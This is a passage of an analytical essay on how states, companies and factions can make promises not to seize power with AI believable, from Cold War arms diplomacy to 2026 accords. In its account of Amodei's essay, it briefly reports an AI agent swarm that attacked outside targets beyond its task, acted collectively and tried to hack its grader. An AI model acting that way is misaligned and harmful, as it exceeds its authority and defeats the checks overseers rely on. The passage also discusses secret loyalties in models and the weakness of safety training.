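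The narrower claim is also less reassuring. It lowers q but gives no information about whether a successful rival could eventually be removed, so it doesn't raise L. If a warning has lowered L to −3 while q is 0.6, the threshold is 33%. If adding the narrower claim lowers q to 0.5, the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 6), or 45%. This is an improvement, but it is still below the original 50% and far below the 83% that the stronger claim seemed to offer.

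In a message to leaders, it might read like this:

> Anyone who tried to seize power with AI now would be gambling. Most weapons still need people to operate them, and those people may refuse. The AI systems that could replace them may not obey. This may change, so the limits on all of us need to be in place before it does.

The last sentence of the message is the hardest to include, because it means admitting that the risk to someone who seizes power may shrink. Leaving it out would make the message more calming today, but legislators would lose the reason to act soon, and leaders who follow AI closely would notice the omission. The writer would also have to keep the message up to date. If an army began to field large numbers of weapons that needed no human operators, the second sentence would become false, and repeating it would mislead the soldiers and officials who could still object.

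## Making a promise of restraint believable: Gorbachev's arms cuts and proposed US commitments on AI

A promise not to seize power does little to calm a rival, because a plotter would make the same promise. If plotters and innocent leaders are equally likely to promise restraint, a faction that put the chance of an attempt at 60% has no reason to change its estimate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk for this reason.

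A leader can make a promise of restraint more believable by making a sacrifice that a plotter would be unwilling to make, or by making the promise hard to break. Governments tried both methods during the Cold War, and Patell and Guest ask how the United States could use them to reassure countries that fear its AI.

### Osgood's plan for small, announced steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for reducing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union without waiting for a treaty. One side would announce a conciliatory step, carry it out without bargaining, and invite a response. If the other side responded in kind, the next step could be riskier. Osgood called the plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and compared it to an arms race in reverse.

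The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. A 1961 student newspaper report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit*, gives some examples: the United States could give up some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first. *Unilateral Initiatives* stresses that such steps fall well short of unilateral disarmament. Supporters accepted that the steps were risky but thought a continuing arms build-up was riskier.

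President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sequence fits Osgood's plan, but the three governments had been negotiating over tests for years, so the announcement may not have brought about the treaty.

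Osgood's safety limit also creates a difficulty, because trustworthy and hostile governments both give up little by taking a small, reversible step. A rival may therefore learn nothing about a government's intentions from such a step.

### How large a step has to be

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A step is informative when it carries a risk that only a trustworthy player would accept.

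*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model. In each round, both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, a trustworthy player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If a player cheats a cooperative rival, the cheat gets 1 if trustworthy and 2 if hostile, and the rival loses 1. If neither cooperates, both get 0. In the two-faction game, the trustworthy player corresponds to a frightened faction, for which R exceeds S, and the hostile player to an ambitious one, for which S exceeds R.

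Suppose each player thinks the other has a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy. If they played only once, a trustworthy player would expect ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0 from cooperating and at best ⅓ × 1 = 0.33 from cheating, so it would not cooperate. Now suppose they first play a round in which every payoff is α times as large as in the main round, and cooperating in that round is the first step. The table gives each player's total expected payoff, assuming that trustworthy rivals take the step, hostile rivals refuse it, and trustworthy rivals then trust anyone who took it.

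| Size of first step (α) | Trustworthy player | Hostile player | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 if it takes the step, 0.10 if it refuses | 0.57 if it takes the step, 0.20 if it refuses | Both |
| 1 | 0.67 if it takes the step, 0.33 if it refuses | 0.33 if it takes the step, 0.67 if it refuses | Only the trustworthy player |
| 3 | 0.67 if it takes the step, 1.00 if it refuses | −0.33 if it takes the step, 2.00 if it refuses | Neither |

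If the step is small, a hostile player will also take it in order to cheat in the main round, so it doesn't distinguish hostile players from trustworthy ones. If the step is very large, even a trustworthy player won't take it, for fear of being the only one to cooperate. Only trustworthy players take a step between these sizes, so taking one shows that a player is trustworthy.

If t is the chance that the other player is trustworthy, and t is below one half, the first step works when its size, α, is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range is 0.67 to 2 when t is one third, but only 0.20 to 0.25 when t is one tenth. Suspicious rivals therefore need smaller first steps and have much less room for error in choosing the size.

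Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can find a suitable first step however little they trust each other. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the main round. As Kydd predicted, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the main round after a medium-sized first step. Fewer than 60% of the players who took the first step were trustworthy when it was worth a fifth of the main round, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice the main round.

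However, low trust reduced cooperation more than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the main round 60–80% of the time, even after medium-sized steps. If leaders behave similarly, a warning that makes rivals more suspicious could weaken even well-chosen attempts to reassure them later.

### Which of Gorbachev's steps persuaded Washington

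Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The moratorium required more of the Soviet Union than the joint statement of November 1985, which was only words. But a government can restart tests whenever it likes, so even a hostile Soviet Union would have lost little by pausing.

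In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It covered all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and Brookings (2016) gives the total eliminated as 2,692. The Soviets gave up about twice as many as the Americans, according to NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, a campaigning account. Destroying missiles is much harder to reverse than pausing tests, and inspectors from each country could check that the other had destroyed its missiles.

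*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses American records to trace how officials interpreted Soviet moves. Reagan's view of Gorbachev began to change in earnest in 1987, after they had met several times. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan backed away from calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. Intelligence analysts were slower to change their minds, writing in an estimate dated 1 December 1988 that Gorbachev's reforms had not yet altered the basic elements of Soviet defence policy. Critics of the INF Treaty objected that it left the Soviet army's numerical advantage in Europe untouched.

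Six days later Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, whatever the West did. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told senators that anyone who had predicted this a week earlier would have seemed crazy. He said that analysts had struggled to get anyone to consider the possibility of a cut of even 50,000 or 60,000.

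American officials accepted that Gorbachev was sincere. Bowen thinks they did so because he had defied his generals and risked his position. But the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still doubted that Soviet aims had changed. In May 1989 Bush said that "promises are never enough". In a September directive, his administration sought changes that the Soviet Union could reverse only at great cost. Intelligence analysts confirmed in October that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe were going ahead as announced. Bush began to reassess Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev in Malta that December. By then, communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe and Soviet troops had not intervened.

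The political risk Gorbachev took made him believable, but it also raised doubts about whether his promises would last. In April 1989 intelligence analysts accepted that he was sincere about his reforms but doubted he could sustain them against opposition at home. Some officials thought each concession made his overthrow more likely. Hardliners did try to overthrow him in August 1991.

### Other explanations for the change in American opinion

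Kydd argues that Gorbachev reassured Americans only when he took costly steps, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. The timing roughly fits, since American opinion moved more after the INF Treaty and the withdrawals than after the moratorium. But Gorbachev was also changing the Soviet political system and meeting American presidents, so we cannot tell from the timing which of these changed opinion.

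*The United States and the End of the Cold War* (Haas, 2007) compares the dates on which American leaders came to believe the Cold War was ending with changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics. It finds that domestic politics fits best, because the leaders changed their minds once they thought that Gorbachev held liberal values and that liberal institutions would probably protect those values. This would explain why Bush could believe Gorbachev was sincere and still wait for institutions that might bind a successor too.

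In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner attributes the treaty to the trust that grew between Reagan and Gorbachev. Bowen found less support for the idea that meetings matter on their own, because Gorbachev's talks with Bush in December 1988 did not change how Bush interpreted the troop cuts.

Economic weakness may also explain the cuts. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that material pressure on Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s was much stronger than earlier scholars had assumed. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army, a hostile leader might have made the same cuts, which would make them weak evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. American sceptics feared that he was saving money to build a more modern army. Soviet weakness could still have been reassuring, because a rival that cannot afford to attack is less dangerous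 whatever its intentions.

Earlier Soviet gestures show how easily a suspicious government can discount a real sacrifice. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, more than twice the size of Gorbachev's. President Eisenhower's officials accepted that the cut was real and that Khrushchev was confronting his own army, but they remained suspicious because the Soviet Union was building nuclear missiles that could replace the soldiers. A ruler who disbanded troops just as AI became able to replace them would rightly face the same suspicion.

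Agreeing on a test in advance does not always help. In 1953 Eisenhower named a peace treaty for Austria as one of the acts that would show Soviet sincerity. Two years later the Soviet Union signed one and agreed to withdraw its troops, but Eisenhower's administration treated this as a ploy in the larger dispute over Germany.

### Five ways to back an American promise about AI

Patell and Guest propose that the United States commit not to threaten the survival of other states, even if AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage. They hope this would make a preventive war against the United States less likely. The table lists the options they consider for making such a commitment credible.

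| Method | When the United States pays | Example for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an enemy |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Money and researchers devoted to making AI models obey published rules | An aggressive government would pay too |
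| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive government would keep paying while it waited |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds and returns only if the United States shows restraint | The gains from attacking could exceed the deposit |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The method removes the option instead of adding a cost | AI systems that cannot, or will not, help to destroy another state | Other countries would find it very hard to check |

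Patell and Guest's appendix shows why sunk costs fail to signal restraint. State A privately knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and sends a signal that costs m. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If B holds back, A gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth V<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. If A uses it, B loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than c. Peace is worth 0 to both.

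Suppose c is 5, V<sub>D</sub> is 15 and V<sub>B</sub> is 20. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 5 to avoid a war that costs 5. An aggressive state would accept up to 20, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to win 15 later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would already deter the restrained one, so observers cannot use sunk costs to tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

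In Kydd's model, a hostile player who takes the first step gives up a good chance to cheat, but an aggressive state in the AI model loses nothing by waiting because its best opportunity comes at the end. Gorbachev's troop cuts were informative partly because they reduced what the Soviet army could do, whereas spending on safety research, however useful, would not limit a government's AI capabilities.

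Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. With a penalty of at least 15, even an aggressive state would gain nothing by using its advantage, so State B would not need to know which kind of state it faced. A returnable deposit of 15 would have the same effect. A larger penalty could reveal an aggressive state, but only one that thought leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as a war, perhaps because a rival might catch up. Such a state would rather fight at once than make the promise.

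### Why today's commitments may not hold later

One obstacle, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a commitment has to work even after AI has changed what the United States can gain and what others can do to it. If the advantage turned out to be worth 150 instead of 15, a penalty of 15 would no longer deter an aggressor. A deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial after rapid economic growth. Other countries normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that dominated them might not care.

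The other obstacle is the type-shift problem, which is that leaders, or their aims, may change. American officials had this fear about Gorbachev. In the appendix, p is the chance that a restrained State A becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. State B expects to lose p × V<sub>B</sub> by holding back and c by fighting, so it holds back only if

p ≤ c / V<sub>B</sub>.

With c at 5 and V<sub>B</sub> at 20, State B can tolerate a 25% chance of a change for the worse. If it thinks the chance is 5% a year, the cumulative chance passes 25% after six years. If a warning about lock-in convinces State B that defeat would be permanent, and V<sub>B</sub> rises to 50, it can tolerate only a 10% chance, which is reached within three years. Describing defeat as worse therefore shortens how long a promise can keep the peace, even if nobody doubts the leader who made it.

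Regular diplomacy can help with this problem because it gives rivals fresh evidence about a government's aims. It would also let American officials find out whether anyone believes their assurances. But a rival's doubts are about how the United States would behave once it had overwhelming power, and talks held beforehand give only limited evidence about that.

### Sovereignty clauses, chips and institutions

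The United States has already publicly committed to respecting other countries' sovereignty, for example in the United Nations Charter. Patell and Guest suggest writing this principle into model specifications. The clause would be a signal even if officials could get round it. It would be a stronger signal if the government audited any removal of the clause, made changes through a public process, and let very few people use versions without it. Each requirement would make breaking the promise somewhat slower or more politically damaging.

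If every American AI system reliably followed such a clause, the promise would become a foreclosure guarantee, but nobody knows how to make AI systems that reliable. Users can still get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo much of its safety training. Rivals would have to check the known systems and satisfy themselves that no secret ones existed. A model that refused to help with an attack might still invent something that made an attack possible, or help build a successor without the clause.

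Patell and Guest consider requiring each AI system to pass the guarantee on to its successors, as a way to reassure rivals about lock-in. They warn that this would make mistakes harder to correct, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in malicious rules indefinitely.

Restrictions built into chips might be easier to trust than promises about models. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a separate processor on each AI chip, which could prove how someone had used the chip and limit its future uses. *Part III* of a series on the technology (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rivals might come to trust it. Two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Or each bloc could build the protective casing for the other's chips. With either design, a bloc could rely on the chips without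 trusting every part of them.

Inspectors would still have to look for tampering. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Aarne and Petrie therefore combine inspections with factory supervision, chip tracking and intelligence work. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. Even then, it would have to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary science.

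Patell and Guest's institutional proposals need no new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, though rivals may not notice the record, and power could change the officials. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a larger role in decisions to use force. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined a significant armed conflict as one involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An AI attack might involve no military personnel and end much sooner. Congress would also have to close exceptions in the rules on covert action that could keep most of its members uninformed indefinitely.

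These proposals also carry a risk. If the Pentagon announced new rules for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that it was close to having them and become more willing to attack. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. The government could reduce the risk by presenting the rules as routine preparation for a capability that may never exist, provided this was true.

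### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also explore ideas that the United States is very unlikely to accept today. In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable and return it only if the United States kept its promise. If the holder returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date and then attack. The United States might avoid this problem by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and using them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

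The deposit would have to grow as an attack became more valuable, and an aggressor might take it back by force. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. The holder could also destroy the deposit as soon as it saw an attack, so that the aggressor would have to strike two targets at once.

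Active shields are weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use in a first strike. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and the rival could verify that the limits were still in place. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would have to recognise an attack, and either side might try to deceive it. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit could be more practical. For example, a missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace would only need to determine its own location.

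Automatic degradation would impose a penalty without waiting for a decision. For example, evidence of an American first strike could trigger a power cut at important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism: sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm, or an enemy that faked the evidence, could disable a country that had attacked nobody. The more severe the penalty, the more certain each side would need to be that the trigger worked.

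### How much doubt a rival starts with

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival felt sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it, though major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might still make it possible. They think real rivals are less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that an American government would use it to destroy other states. A rival may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise has to hold only until then.

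Suppose a rival will start a preventive war if it sees more than a 25% chance of destruction, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would misuse a decisive advantage. If the rival is certain that the United States will get that advantage, reassurance has to reduce the 60% to 25%. But if it sees only a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that the United States would then get it, the rival's estimate of the overall risk is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%. Reassurance then only has to reduce the 60% to 51%.

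A modest commitment might achieve the smaller change, but the larger one could require something like escrow. A warning about lock-in that presents a decisive advantage as certain pushes rivals towards the harder case. Authors can help by stating their doubts plainly, including doubts about whether such an advantage is possible.

One objection is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that these concessions would serve its own interest, since a war with a comparable power would be extremely damaging even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. Their argument is convincing if preventive war is a serious risk, but the researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely it is. If the risk is very small, measures that require small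 sacrifices, such as sovereignty clauses, may be worthwhile, while placing the country's AI chips abroad is not. Patell and Guest also recognise that if the United States had a reliable way of making commitments, rivals could exploit it by demanding unreasonable ones.

### From states to companies and domestic factions

Most of Patell and Guest's measures apply to the US government, although companies are building the most powerful AI. Patell and Guest expect the government to buy these systems or work more closely with the companies, and they point out that foreign governments may assume close ties anyway. Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to American state power. A company's promise may therefore do little to reassure China unless the US government accepts matching limits.

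Courts can enforce promises inside a country in a way that nobody can between states. A company could sign a contract to share its best systems with auditors and to pay a large penalty if it hid one. This works only while the courts have power over the company. If a breach would let the company escape their control, the penalty has to take effect before it escapes, for instance through independent data-centre owners who can cut off its access to chips.

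A president is harder to bind, because the president can cancel an executive order and commands forces that could take back almost anything held in escrow within the country. A law that gives legislators, judges and several commanders a role in any use of military AI would make a promise of restraint more believable, because a president could not undo it alone.

If Bowen is right about Gorbachev, executives and presidents can make their promises more believable by accepting a real risk of losing office. An AI executive could let an outside board dismiss them for breaking a safety rule. But rivals would then wonder who might take over, so the rule has to bind the company and not only its current chief. It also has to remain binding if the company is sold or the government takes it over.

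Unilateral delays, such as those Anthropic announced in 2026, resemble Osgood's first steps. They can prompt a response, but an ambitious company with a comfortable lead could also delay briefly without losing that lead. A faction shows restraint more convincingly by giving up something it would need to seize power. A general might divide control of autonomous weapons among several officers, or a company might give competitors and auditors access to its best systems. Such steps make a seizure of power less likely to succeed even if the faction's intentions later change.

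Limits that one side accepts alone can also raise a rival's chance of success. In the two-faction game, suppose both sides start with q at 0.6, and one company accepts limits that reduce its own q to 0.5 but increase its competitor's to 0.7. The company's threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%, while the competitor's falls to 25%. The company is now less dangerous, but its competitor has more reason to move unless it also believes the chance of an attempt by the company is below 25%. The company could avoid this by preparing the limits in public and bringing them into force on the day its competitor accepts the same ones.

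## Jointly agreed rules in 2026: pacing offers, the White House accord and the Paris Call

Between September and November 2026, AI companies and governments announced several limits on how companies develop AI. Some bound only the company that announced them, while others bound several competitors on the same day. Rivals who fear one another could learn from these limits who is willing to hold back, although nobody designed them mainly to prevent a seizure of power.

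### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should slow how quickly they make their models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and they tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

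He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce that danger. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm this.

His plan would first have each leading company give evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could then check the company's safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Lastly, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

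Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Like Osgood's first steps, this was a concession announced without bargaining, in the hope that others would match it. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes one way this can happen. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

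Evaluators with this access could see the training process, where an executive could insert a secret loyalty. But Amodei describes their job as looking for misaligned models and broken safety commitments. An executive who used obedient models to gain power might not break any safety commitment. Asking the evaluators to also look for secret loyalties and unusual internal use of models would add little work, since they would already be on site.

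### How the essay sounded in Beijing

In his September essay, Amodei also asked the United States to hold China back. He urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and he wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. His company, Anthropic, had already argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

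*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports China's response to Amodei's essay. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry and the state-run newspaper Global Times also criticised the essay. None of them seems to have been persuaded by its statement that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China.

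Chinese officials would probably have objected to chip controls however politely Amodei had asked for them, so their replies are weak evidence of what they privately believe. But Western readers had noticed the same tone in his earlier writing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says his June essay treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

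The two-faction game shows how the same essay could make China both weaker and more dangerous. Suppose Beijing thinks chip controls reduce its chance of winning a contest for dominance from 60% to 50%. It then does better by moving first only if it puts the chance of an American attempt above 62.5%, up from 50%, which gives it a reason to wait. But if the controls and the language around them also raise that estimate from 40% to 70%, moving first becomes the better choice. The controls add a preventive motive as well, because a 50% chance of winning today might fall to 30% in two years.

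Amodei has a serious argument for refusing to let China lead. By nonplus's estimates, an autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power, and a slowdown that caused this would protect poorly against lock-in. Amodei also had to consider his audience in Washington. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, said that the United States was ahead of China, and repeated that "whoever wins AI, wins". A proposal to give up the American lead would have had no chance with him. Amodei may have needed the passages that alarmed Beijing to get a hearing in Washington.

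One can support export controls without adversarial language, however. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about the controls but doubted that an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes. That post was about an earlier essay, but the same doubt applies equally to the November one, where Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

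Saying what would end the controls might also help. If they have no end date, Beijing can expect only to fall further behind by waiting. If Washington offered to relax them once both countries had accepted inspections, Beijing would have a reason to wait and could work toward inspections in the meantime. But the United States would be giving up some of its lead in return for inspections that might not work.

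The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to an earlier proposal by Amodei, argues that the governance of such large risks must extend beyond one coalition. It calls for the United Nations to start a process on verification and for an international body with authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. This would be far more symmetric than Amodei's plan, but Washington and Beijing would both have to accept an authority above them.

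### A hotline for AI incidents

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were due to meet on 24 September. In connection with Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this step in his November essay. The hotline is the only measure from that autumn that includes both the US and Chinese governments, which have the most reason to fear each other.

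Its best use may be to keep an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose American AI agents break into Chinese computer systems without anybody's orders, as OpenAI's agents did to other targets. Beijing has to decide whether this is the beginning of an attempt at dominance. Say that it put the chance of an attempt at 10% beforehand, that an attempt would certainly involve such a break-in, and that without an attempt there was still a 20% chance of one by accident. It should now put the chance of an attempt at

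0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%.

Suppose Washington would promptly report 90% of accidents, and would falsely report an accident in 30% of real attempts. A call then lowers the estimated probability of a real attempt to 16%, which is enough to prevent an attack if the threshold for attacking is 25%. But if no call comes, the estimate rises to 80%, because an innocent government would probably have called. A hotline can therefore increase the danger if a government is slow to learn what its own companies' models have done. To benefit from a hotline, each government needs its companies to report incidents to it first.

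The hotline does not let either government inspect the other. Each hears only what the other decides to tell it, and a government planning to seize a decisive advantage would not report its plans. The agreement also did not lead Trump towards wider cooperation, at least not immediately. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused such cooperation despite the progress made with Xi.

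### What the White House accord asks of its signatories

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

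Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. It asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
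- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

These layers deal with accidents and misuse. The team and the auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". That is a sensible test for a faulty model, but it is poor at detecting a disloyal chief executive, because a model he intended to serve him personally would be operating as intended. The board committee comes closest to a safeguard against a seizure of power. Its independent directors might be able to remove a chief executive, but they would first have to hear about the problem.

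President Trump signed the accord, but its four layers apply only to companies and do not stop a head of government from using AI to take or keep power. Forethought's 2025 proposals would have limited both companies and heads of government. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later.

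If the main penalty for a breach is the president's displeasure, the accord could give him a little more power over the companies. He could overlook a friendly company's breaches and punish an unfriendly company through contracts or public attacks. A law with fixed penalties, applied by a court, would leave him less room to do this. There is no sign that Trump has used the accord this way, but an alliance between a president and a leading company is among the dangers that nonplus ranks highest.

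Competitors can probably find out whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a committee, but they will have more trouble learning what the auditor found, since the reports go to the company's own board. Foreign governments know even less. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House would share its separate framework for vetting new models only with a select group of companies. Secrecy may make the tests harder to cheat, but a Chinese official has no way of knowing whether those tests would stop an American company from building a weapon.

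Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because an executive who hoped to seize power could sign it, enjoy the president's goodwill and change nothing important. The accord does have one advantage over unilateral promises. Direct competitors accepted the same terms together, so each knows what all of them promised and knows that the others know it too.

### How competitors responded

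*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Their companies then signed the accord, whose third layer resembles Amodei's proposal for evaluators. Occasional visits by an outside auditor would satisfy the accord, but Amodei wanted evaluators to have continuing access.

OpenAI held its annual developer conference on the day of the signing. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company presented a long list of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

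Altman did announce one sacrifice, which was that OpenAI would put off selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company under less pressure from shareholders might find it easier to delay a risky product. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay would not necessarily leave it short of money. Staying private also lets a company disclose less than a listing would require. Anthropic, for example, warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

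The signatories also disagreed about whether the accord was complete. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. If one side expects further steps and the other does not, each may later accuse the other of bad faith.

### The Paris Call and Anthropic's delay

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

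The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. It brought in governments that the White House accord had left out, but not the two whose fear of each other matters most. Strict limits on the signatories alone could have raised the non-signatories' chances of winning a race. The Call's limits are too loose to have that effect or to give anyone much reassurance.

On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own. Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

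The 14-day wait is the step most relevant to lock-in. A company could pull decisively ahead if each model quickly helped to build the next, and the wait slows that process. For a company that finished a new model every two months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter, or by less if the previous model continued the research in the meantime. The table compares this step with the others.

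| Measure | Whom it binds | What a rival can check | What follows a breach | Bearing on a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic | Whatever the evaluators can report | Damage to Anthropic's reputation | Indirect: they might notice a secret loyalty |
| US–China hotline, September | Both governments | Only what the other side reports | More suspicion | Indirect: fewer accidents mistaken for attacks |
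| White House accord, 29 September | Six American companies | Whether an auditor and a committee exist | No legal penalty | Slight: independent directors receive reports |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Incident alerts and some outside tests | No clear penalty | Slight: its promises concern testing and incidents |
| Training delay and 14-day wait, 30 November | Anthropic | Little, unless evaluators confirm it | Damage to Anthropic's reputation | Indirect: both slow a breakaway lead |

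### Objections to letting the leader set the pace

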